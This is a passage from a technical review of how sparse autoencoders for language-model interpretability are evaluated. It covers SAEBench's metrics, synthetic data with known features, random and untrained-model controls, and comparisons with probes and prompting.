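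Averaging could still be useful if the metrics were noisy measurements of the same quality, because their errors would partly cancel. Chanin found limited support for this. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 across four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 across four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting. An average might therefore separate good designs from poor ones, but it would help little in choosing between close variants, which is the more common task.

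Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that SAEBench's eight metrics serve no stated common objective, so nobody can say why these eight are needed. They propose that the objective should be to provide units in which people can express explanations of a model's decisions, and they derive five criteria from it: each concept should have only one latent, each latent should represent only one concept, the dictionary should cover all the concepts, no latent should go unused, and few latents should be active on any input.

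The objection is partly fair. Karvonen and colleagues describe an ideal SAE, one that breaks activations into interpretable and independent units that faithfully represent the model's state, but they don't derive their metrics from that ideal. Zhang and Wang's criteria make the purpose of each measurement clearer. These criteria don't remove the need to weight the measurements, because a user may still have to choose between an SAE that covers more concepts and one with fewer active latents.

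Zhang and Wang also show that a single metric can depend on an unstated choice about how much each latent counts. Across the SAEs they tested, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30 percent. The latents that contributed most were also less interpretable than the rest. SAEBench's interpretability test samples 1,000 latents at random and counts them equally, so for an SAE with 65,536 latents, it would usually include none of those ten.

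### Choosing among the metrics

Without an overall score, each researcher has to decide which results to report. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) tested SAEs trained on whitened activations, which are rescaled to vary equally in every direction. It reported loss recovered, explained variance, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, partly because its language models had fewer than 2 billion parameters and these metrics were considered robust at that size. In a later audit, Chanin advised against two of the five. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also compared SAEs trained on whitened activations, but reported sae-probes and RAVEL. Both choices are defensible, but the papers have no test in common, so readers can't compare their results directly.

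Free choice of metrics also makes it easy to find a favourable result. If four similar SAEs were ranked at random on eight unrelated metrics, each would have about a 90 percent chance of coming first on at least one. With correlations as low as 0.08, close variants may be near that situation. Publishing all eight results would make such selection visible, and most research groups could do so because the evaluations take under two hours per SAE after setup.

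## Tests on data whose true features are known

Choosing among SAEBench's metrics would be easier if researchers knew which ones score better SAEs higher. They can't find this out from language models, because nobody knows those models' true features. On data whose true features are known, researchers can grade each SAE by how well it recovers them, then grade a metric by whether it ranks the SAEs in the same order.

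Suppose four SAEs recover 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of the features. A metric that scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 ranks them correctly, so its Spearman correlation with the true recovery rates is 1. A metric that scores them 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 puts the best SAE last, and its correlation is −0.4.

### Chess boards and indirect objects

Two studies from 2024 used language models in which some of the relevant concepts were known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* used small models trained only on lists of chess or Othello moves. These models represent the state of the board internally, so an SAE might find concepts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such concepts, one for each combination of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares.

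The study gave each SAE two scores. Coverage finds the latent that best detects each concept and averages the F1 scores of these latents. Board reconstruction tests whether latents that are right at least 95 percent of the time can together recover the position. The best SAE scores on chess were 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction, while linear probes reached 0.98 on both. Coverage is probably lower because some latents represent common arrangements of several pieces. Such a latent is reliable when it fires, but it misses the same piece when the pieces around it are different. Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved both scores, although the usual plot of loss recovered against L0 showed no gain.

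In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier research had shown that the model relies on three facts: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and their order. To build a supervised dictionary, Makelov and colleagues computed a vector for each value of each fact by averaging the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average. To change "Mary" to another name, they subtracted the vector for "Mary" and added the vector for the new name.

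These edits produced the intended prediction more than 80 percent of the time. With SAEs trained on ordinary web text, Makelov and colleagues often had to change 32 or more latents to get a noticeable effect. Those SAEs gave about as much control as SAEs trained on the task with fixed random decoder directions. The team did not tune its SAEs exhaustively, so these results provide little evidence about the best SAEs of the time, let alone later designs.

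The researchers also used the supervised dictionary to investigate why SAEs missed a concept. At one point in the model, the activations represented both names, but the SAEs learned many latents for the name with slightly larger vectors and few for the other. When the researchers shrank the larger vectors, the SAEs learned more latents for the other name.

In both studies, people chose the concepts, so a low score, as in sparse probing, need not be the SAE's fault.

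### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by not using a language model. It builds activations directly from features fixed in advance. The standard version has 16,384 features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space.

Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has 85 features: one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The features have no meanings, but the trees imitate hierarchies such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.

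The software makes each activation in five steps:

1. It draws a number for every feature from a normal distribution, with weak correlations so that some features tend to fire together.
2. It turns on each feature whose number exceeds that feature's threshold. A threshold of 2, for example, makes a feature fire about 2.3 percent of the time. The intended rates run from 40 percent for the commonest feature down to 0.05 percent.
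3. It turns off any feature whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, it keeps one at random.
4. It gives each remaining feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5, and scales a child's strength by its parent's.
5. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a small fixed bias.

Suppose "animal", "dog" and "bird" all pass their thresholds. Step 3 keeps only one of the two children, say "dog". If "animal" has an average strength of 5 but fires at 6 this time, the strength of "dog" is scaled by the same ratio, from 4.5 to 4.5 × 6/5 = 5.4. The activation then contains 6 times the "animal" direction, 5.4 times the "dog" direction and whatever else fired. On average, 34 features are active at once.

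The SAE receives only the resulting 768 numbers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect SAEs on language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. Training the SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card.

### Scoring directions and firing

The first of the benchmark's two main scores, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares the directions of the latents with those of the true features. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the pairs.

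Requiring each latent to match a different feature penalises duplicates. Suppose two latents have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with feature A, and 0.1 and 0.3 with feature B. The best pairing matches the first latent to A and the second to B, so the MCC is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. If both could be matched to A, the average would be 0.85. A dictionary of random directions would score about 0.15 rather than zero, because with 16,384 features, some feature is always fairly close to each direction by chance.

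The second score is the F1 of each latent as a detector of its closest feature, averaged over latents. If a feature is present in 100 activations and its latent fires on 120, including 90 of those 100, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.82. Absorption lowers recall, because the general latent fails to fire on some activations that contain its feature, and firing on unrelated features lowers precision.

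### How the designs did

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs for each setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored similarly on every measure. For all the designs, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

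The Matryoshka result matches SAEBench's findings on Gemma-2-2B, but about two-thirds of the features in the test data belong to trees, the kind of structure that Matryoshka's nested dictionaries are built for. Matryoshka still led when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper and when they changed the features' correlations, firing rates and overlap. None of these variations removed the trees, so the experiments don't show whether Matryoshka would also lead on features without a hierarchy.

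The most surprising result was that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which SAEBench's comparison did not include, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. A Matching Pursuit SAE computes its latents one at a time rather than all at once. It selects the latent that overlaps most with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on what is left.

Matching Pursuit can select a feature that is absent, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both active at strength 1, so the activation is (1, 1), and a third feature, with direction (0.71, 0.71), is absent. The activation's overlap is 1 with each active feature but 1.41 with the absent one, so Matching Pursuit selects the absent feature first. That feature alone reconstructs the activation perfectly, so the algorithm doesn't go on to select the two active ones.

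Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the size of the activation from 256 to 1,536 numbers to test whether such accidental overlaps were responsible. The same features overlap more in a smaller space. With more overlap, the other designs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more while its MCC and F1 fell. This is direct evidence that better reconstruction can come with worse features. Tests on a language model could not have provided it, because the model's true features are unknown.

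No SAE design came near a perfect score. Logistic regression probes trained on the labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activations. Part of the SAEs' shortfall may come from the scoring, because each probe's threshold was tuned to maximise its F1, while a latent counts as firing whenever its value is above zero. Another part comes from the narrow dictionary, which pushes the SAE to mix several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think SAEs should solve this mixing problem, since they expect it in language models too.

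The paper concludes that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs rather than the assumption that models represent features as directions. The experiment supports the claim about design and training, because SAEs fail even when the assumption is true. But it can't show whether the assumption is true of language models, where both problems may be present.

### Grading the metrics

In his 2026 audit, Chanin used the same data to test three of SAEBench's metrics. He trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He also included three deliberately broken SAEs (two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder directions) and a perfect "oracle". The oracle's 4,096 latents exactly match the 4,096 most common features in direction and firing, so its MCC and F1 are 1.

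He then built synthetic versions of the tests:

- Sparse probing has 92 yes-or-no tasks. Some ask whether a single feature is active, and others combine two or three, because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter. "Mixed" tasks combine a common feature with one that is probably too rare for the SAE to have learned.
- TPP uses groups of four features with the same parent, in place of related professions.
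- SCR uses pairs of concepts from different trees, in place of profession and gender.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric and each of the two true scores across the 35 trained SAEs. Here, TPP and SCR use only features common enough for the SAEs to have learned.

| Metric | Latents used or ablated | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single common features | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
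| Sparse probing, single common features | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, mixed concepts | 1 | +0.55 | +0.52 |
| Sparse probing, mixed concepts | 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 100 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either true score, since the two scores measure different things. Sparse probing does well by that standard, and he calls it reasonably well calibrated. Its highest correlation for mixed concepts is +0.82, using 16 latents, but this falls to +0.55 with one latent, SAEBench's main setting. A correlation of +0.55 is still useful, but a researcher comparing two similar SAEs could easily rank them wrongly.

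Sparse probing also saturates. With 16 latents and single features, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 in accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Saturation may matter less on language models, where the accuracies in Chanin's runs were well below the maximum.

Some of the correlations may be due to sparsity. In four of the five designs, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose, while MCC stayed level or rose slightly. A metric that simply gave higher scores to SAEs with more active latents could therefore correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1. TPP has this pattern at 100 and 500 ablated latents, which fits its high score for a dense, untrained SAE. Correlations among SAEs with the same L0 would separate quality from sparsity, but with only five designs at each L0, they would be very imprecise.

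The evidence against TPP is strong. TPP scores show no correlation with MCC and a clearly negative correlation with F1 at Chanin's standard setting of 10 ablated latents. They correlated better with MCC (+0.42) on groups of features that were probably too rare for the SAEs to have learned. Chanin suggests that TPP scores depend on how an SAE mixes features rather than how well it represents them.

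### Why a perfect SAE can lose on SCR

SCR is harder to judge. With 10 latents ablated, it correlated positively with both true scores, about as strongly as sparse probing with one latent. But at that setting, the oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more latents ablated, SCR's correlation with MCC was negative.

One likely reason is that a perfect SAE needs very few latents for each concept. The unwanted cue in this test is either one feature or a choice between two, so it occupies one or two latents in the oracle. The test still ablates ten, and the other eight or nine may include latents that help the probe recognise the wanted cue, so removing them can lower the score. An SAE that spreads the unwanted cue over ten latents avoids this problem because all ten ablated latents encode that cue. Ablating 500 latents makes the problem much worse because it removes an eighth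 of the dictionary.

If this explanation is right, SCR may work better on language models, where a concept like gender probably involves more than two features. Nobody knows how many, so a researcher can't tell whether a given setting penalises the best SAEs. The synthetic results alone would justify avoiding large settings and treating small differences at a setting of 10 with caution. Chanin advises abandoning SCR partly because of other evidence, including scores that got worse as some SAEs trained.

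### Would the results hold on a language model?

Nobody knows how closely the synthetic data resemble a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to choose the number of features, the correlations and the depth of the trees without knowing the true values, and that some concepts may not be single directions. They defend their choices by noting that the benchmark reproduces five patterns seen on real models, including the strong results of Matryoshka SAEs and the near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. This makes the data more credible, but all five were already known, so none was a prediction that could have failed.

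They present the benchmark as a lower bound, arguing that a design that fails under such favourable conditions has little hope on a language model. That argument holds as far as the assumption of linear features goes, but the benchmark's features may overlap more than those of a large language model. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. They estimate that this is comparable to the overlap among a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but far more than trillions of features would cause in a large modern model. A design that struggles mainly with overlap, as Matching Pursuit seems to, might do better on such a large model than on the benchmark.

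The metrics' grades also depend on the generator's settings. Chanin made three variations of the data and trained five new SAEs on each. The table gives each metric's correlation with MCC across the five SAEs for each variation. SCR uses 10 ablated latents, and sparse probing uses 16 latents on single common features.

| Change to the data | SCR | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths vary more | +0.90 | +0.90 |
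| Features fire half as often | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | −0.10 | +1.00 |

Chanin treats the −0.10 as a serious failure of SCR but attributes sparse probing's 0.00 to an irregular relationship between MCC and L0 in that variation. There is too little evidence to judge the two results so differently. With only five SAEs, moving one from first place to last can lower the correlation from 1 to 0, and each variation used a single set of tasks. The figures show that the accuracy of both metrics varies, but they don't precisely measure the difference between them.

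Two important metrics, automated interpretability and RAVEL, can't be tested on these data because the first needs text for a judge to read and the second needs a model whose answers can change. For RAVEL, the closest thing to a known answer is a supervised dictionary like the one Makelov and colleagues built, which provides a reference edit for each fact. The absorption score could be tested on the synthetic trees, since they create the conditions that cause absorption, but the audit doesn't include it.

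Chanin co-wrote SAEBench, SynthSAEBench and the audit. His criticism of a suite he helped create is hardly self-serving, but it relies on a standard of truth that he also helped design. He has published the code and many of the SAEs, so another group could repeat the test with a generator built on different assumptions.

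## Tests on deliberately bad autoencoders and untrained models

Synthetic data can't test automated interpretability or RAVEL, but researchers can check these metrics with a negative control that should score poorly, such as an SAE with random weights. If it scores nearly as high as a trained SAE, most of the trained SAE's score must come from something other than what it learned. A low score is less informative, because a metric can separate very bad SAEs from good ones and still rank two good SAEs wrongly.

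### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap and colleagues kept the SAEs normal and changed the language model. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models, and trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each:

- The ordinary trained model.
- The model as it was before any training, which Pythia's developers also published.
- A model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One variant kept the trained embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting vector, and another randomised those too.
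- A noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word enters the model differently each time.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. The judge then saw texts with some tokens marked and decided whether the marked tokens activate the latent. On Pythia-6.9B, the interpretability scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also similar in many settings. On the smallest models, the random versions had noticeably lower interpretability scores.

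The noise control suggests that this happens because a random network still receives the same starting vector each time it reads "Paris". An SAE can therefore learn a latent for that word, and "the word Paris" accurately describes it. To check this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later latents represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise like this. High entropy is not in itself a sign of quality, since the noise control had high entropy throughout.

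Random layers can also preserve sparse structure. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z is a list of strengths, mostly zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active at the same strengths, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can also make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

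An SAE trained on a random network may therefore be describing that network correctly. The experiment shows that a high average interpretability score is not evidence that the language model learned the concepts described. It doesn't show that the descriptions are wrong or that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and Heap and colleagues claim neither.

### SAEBench's version of the experiment

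Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more metrics. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents on layer 10 of the trained Pythia-1B and on the same layer of the model before training. The SAEs on the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The SAEs on the untrained model scored higher on TPP.

The interpretability result is close to that of Heap and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference may come partly from the test, since SAEBench's judge classifies whole texts instead of marked tokens. However, Heap and colleagues also ran a whole-text test on models of up to 1 billion parameters and again found similar scores for trained and random models.

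Karvonen and colleagues warn that their metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same language model. A probe on the raw activations was 94 percent accurate on the trained model and 84 percent accurate on the untrained one. Part of the gap in sparse probing may therefore come from differences in what the two models represent, rather than in the quality of their SAEs. The 84 percent accuracy also suggests that word cues alone are enough to recognise many of the concepts in these tests.

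The same problem affects reconstruction. Loss recovered is meaningless for a model that can't predict text, so Karvonen and colleagues used the KL divergence from the original model's predictions:

```
KL score = (KL after zeroing − KL with the SAE) / KL after zeroing
```

Suppose zeroing the activation produces a divergence of 10 in the trained model, and the SAE's reconstruction produces 0.5. The score is 9.5/10 = 0.95. If the untrained model's divergences are 0.02 and 0.01, its score is only 0.5, although its SAE disturbed the predictions far less in absolute terms. In the actual tests, the SAEs on the trained model had both higher scores and higher absolute divergences.

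Karvonen and colleagues also caution against treating the TPP result as a fault in the metric, because probes on the untrained model start with much lower accuracy. But a probe that starts lower has less accuracy to lose, so this doesn't by itself explain a higher TPP score. Perhaps the probes on the untrained model rely on a few words, such as "dental", that have their own latents, so ablating those latents lowers accuracy more. The same caution applies equally to SCR, where the result favoured the trained model.

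### SAEs with random parts

A more direct control keeps the trained language model and damages the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, alongside three handicapped versions:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder trains normally.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains normally.
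- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and never change, but the activation thresholds and the decoder train normally.

The table gives average scores over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
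| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing, which RAVEL measures. They cite a baseline score of 0.69 against 0.72 for trained SAEs on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder is close to trained SAEs on probing with one latent but far behind them on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder matches them on RAVEL but is well behind on probing with five latents.

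On interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. Both scores are far above the test's floor, which is 0.5 rather than the 0.71 in SAEBench's test because this test used equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 percent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

The statistics also don't support saying that handicapped SAEs "match" fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between a fully trained SAE and a handicapped one, across two language models, three layers and two SAE designs. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing with one latent and in 20 on RAVEL. The other comparisons showed no significant advantage for the fully trained SAE, but with three training runs per version, this is weak evidence that the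 SAEs are equally good.

Some of the near-ties on RAVEL occurred because all the SAEs produced hardly any useful edits. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509, while an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. The layer 12 result is more interesting because the trained SAE scored well above 0.5 there.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

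The soft-frozen decoder provides the strongest evidence for the claim about causal editing, but its directions are only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point is 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which is set by training. A latent that starts perpendicular to a true feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, about 30 times the typical overlap between unrelated directions in this space.

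Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but a latent that is only partly aligned with it can still be useful for editing.

The paper's test of stricter limits supports this reading. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the part of each direction chosen by training shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.31, yet the RAVEL score falls only from 0.728 to 0.681. When the directions can't move at all, the score falls to about 0.56. So most of the ability to edit seems to come from a small learned adjustment, which an SAE with truly random directions would lack.

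Korznikov and colleagues found that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 80 percent of the variance after 5 percent of its training, compared with 86 percent at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. They suggest that SAEs may reach good scores through small adjustments to these directions instead of discovering the model's features. In their synthetic experiments, SAEs also scored well on reconstruction while recovering few of the true features. RAVEL, at least, doesn't distinguish a decoder kept close to its random starting point from one that trained freely.

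### Shuffled decoders and random weights

Chanin altered a trained SAE instead of restricting one during training. He started with a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 125. In one version, he shuffled the decoder so that each latent fires on the same tokens as before but adds another latent's direction to the reconstruction. For example, the latent for French might add the direction for commas. In the other version, he gave the SAE random weights and adjusted only a single activation threshold to keep L0 at about 125.

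The table gives his averages over three runs, which used a reduced set-up for some tests. Both probing tests use five latents, and SCR and TPP ablate ten.

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
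| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling had no measurable effect on the first three metrics because they use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. This is acceptable for detecting a concept, but the scores provide no evidence that a latent's direction is the right one to add when steering a model.

RAVEL falls to 0.290, well below the 0.5 for an edit that changes nothing, probably because it doesn't add back the reconstruction error. A shuffled decoder produces a badly wrong activation, so the model probably fails even on the attributes the edit should have left alone. The drop therefore doesn't show how sensitive RAVEL is to milder faults in the directions. SCR and TPP add the error back, so SCR's fall to zero is easier to interpret.

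The fall in TPP is less certain, because the original SAE's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 over only three runs. Chanin nevertheless describes the fall as well outside the noise.

The SAE with random weights scored lower than the original on all six metrics, but its 0.744 on sparse probing is still high for an SAE that has learned nothing. The test selects the latents that best separate the labelled texts, and there are 16,384 to choose from. Random directions typically overlap by only about 0.02, but the best of that many will overlap with a given concept's direction by about 0.08. A probe can combine five such latents and set its own cut-off. The original SAE scored 0.358 above chance, but only 0.114 above the random SAE.

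### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Korznikov and colleagues report that random baselines do about as well as trained SAEs, but Chanin reports that a random SAE does worse on every metric. The table shows how much training each SAE had.

| SAE | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Trained | Random |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Partly trained |
| Frozen encoder | Random, with trained thresholds | Trained |
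| Shuffled decoder | Trained | Trained, but matched to the wrong latents |
| Random weights | Random, with one tuned threshold | Random |

The two studies' results agree when the encoder is random in both. On sparse probing with five latents, which depends only on the encoder, Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder scored 0.731 (0.118 below its trained counterpart) and Chanin's SAE with random weights scored 0.744 (0.114 below). Such close agreement is partly luck, because the SAEs differed in width and Chanin used fewer datasets. Korznikov and colleagues call the gaps at this setting modest, while Chanin describes the random SAE as falling well below the original.

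The studies' RAVEL results differ because only one study trained the decoder. The frozen encoder with a trained decoder scored 0.641, while the SAE with entirely random weights scored 0.291. A trained decoder can learn a useful direction for whatever pattern of tokens each random latent fires on. RAVEL's trained mask can then select the most useful latents, even from a mediocre dictionary.

The soft-frozen version's high interpretability score is also less surprising because its encoder trained normally and the test never uses the decoder directly.

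### Which controls to report

Every SAE's score should appear beside the score of an SAE with random weights and the same width and L0, which shows how much of the score requires no learning. If the score might be cited as evidence about the latents' directions, the score of a shuffled copy of the tested SAE should appear too. Neither control requires training, so each adds only evaluation time.

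Baselines can also help choose a metric's settings. SAEBench focuses on sparse probing with one latent, but Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs' lead over the PCA baseline grows substantially when the probe uses five latents instead of one. In the experiments on layer 12, the same change increased the fully trained BatchTopK SAE's lead over the frozen encoder from 0.083 to 0.118. Five latents therefore separate trained SAEs from bad ones more clearly, though one latent may be easier for a person to use.

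Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines on the same data as any new design, with several runs where possible, and measuring the gap on each metric separately. This is a better test of what training adds, but it takes more compute, since each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on an Nvidia A100 data-centre graphics card. It makes more sense for a paper claiming that a new architecture finds more meaningful latents than for routine tuning.

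Untrained language models are the right control for the claim that SAE latents reveal what a model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend using this baseline routinely. The comparison should include probes on the raw activations of both the trained and untrained models. Without them, readers can't tell whether the SAE is worse or the untrained model has less for it to find.

A suite with all these controls would still need other tests of its metrics. SCR fell to zero for both of Chanin's sabotaged SAEs, but on synthetic data it ranked a perfect SAE below several trained ones.

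## Comparisons with probes, prompting and other methods

An SAE that outperforms every other SAE, and every deliberately degraded copy of itself, may still not be worth using if a simpler method does the same job better. For example, one can detect a concept by training a probe on labelled texts, or get a model to write about a concept by asking it to. In the first four months of 2025, four teams published comparisons that include such methods, and SAEs did worse in most of them.

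### AxBench: detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods recognise a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. It used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with written descriptions of the latents in Gemma Scope SAEs, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

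For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training responses that include it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses as negatives. The test texts also include hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

Wu and colleagues compared more than a dozen methods, including these:

- Difference in means subtracts the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive texts. If the averages are (2, 1) and (0.5, 1), the concept's direction is (1.5, 0). Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations steers the model.
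- ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, also has one direction per concept, but training adjusts that direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the positive responses.
- LoRA and LoReFT are forms of finetuning that train a small number of extra parameters on the positive responses.
- Prompting means asking a language model to rate how strongly a text expresses the concept or, for steering, putting a request to include the concept before the user's instruction.
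- The SAE method uses the latent whose description supplied the concept. In a second version, the team picked whichever latent best separated the 144 training texts.

As described earlier, a language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, and the steering score is their harmonic mean. For methods with an adjustable strength, the team tried 14 values for each concept. The table gives averages over the four layers.

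| Method | Trains or selects on labelled texts | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Yes | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
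| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |

Using labelled texts to choose the latent removes most of the SAEs' shortfall in detection. The dictionary usually contained a good detector, but the written description identified the wrong latent. This is a limited success, because a classifier that uses only word counts, and no information from inside the model, does about as well. Wu and colleagues attribute the word-count classifier's score to statistical patterns in text written by language models.

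Better feature selection did not improve steering. The linear probe's results help explain why. It was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that separates two sets of texts does not necessarily change what the model writes. Steering with a single direction does not explain the SAEs' low score, because ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction and scores more than three times as high.

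An answer scores zero if any of its three ratings is zero, so low averages mostly reflect failed answers. If every successful answer scored 1.5, for example, SAE steering would have worked on 11 percent of attempts and prompting on 60 percent. The gap was wider on the larger model, because prompting rose from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B while the SAEs stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 throughout. The SAEs lost to difference in means on 59 percent of concepts, counting ties as half, which is a smaller deficit than the averages suggest.

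Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' results are partly due to Neuronpedia's descriptions, which tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. For Gemma-2-2B, they also had to steer the instruction-tuned model with SAEs trained on the base model.

### Probes on latents against probes on activations

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain information that the activation lacks. A probe on the latents can only outperform one on the activation if the SAE makes the information easier to use. That should help most when labelled data are scarce or unreliable, because a probe that chooses among a few meaningful latents is less likely to fit chance patterns.

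Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with the 113 tasks that later became sae-probes. They trained five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on raw activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They also trained logistic regressions on 16 or 128 SAE latents from the same layer. Their "quiver of arrows" procedure measures how much a practitioner gains from adding SAE probes to the available methods. For each task, the practitioner picks the method with the best validation score, and only that method's test score counts.

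Adding SAE probes to the available methods can lower test performance. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner who chooses by validation score would pick the SAE probe and get 0.87 on the test data instead of 0.89. Something similar happened with plentiful, balanced data, where the SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of 113 tasks and the average test score fell slightly.

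The harder conditions did not change the outcome:

- With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any size.
- The same was true when positive examples made up anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the data.
- With up to half of the training labels flipped at random, validation data became unreliable too, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better.
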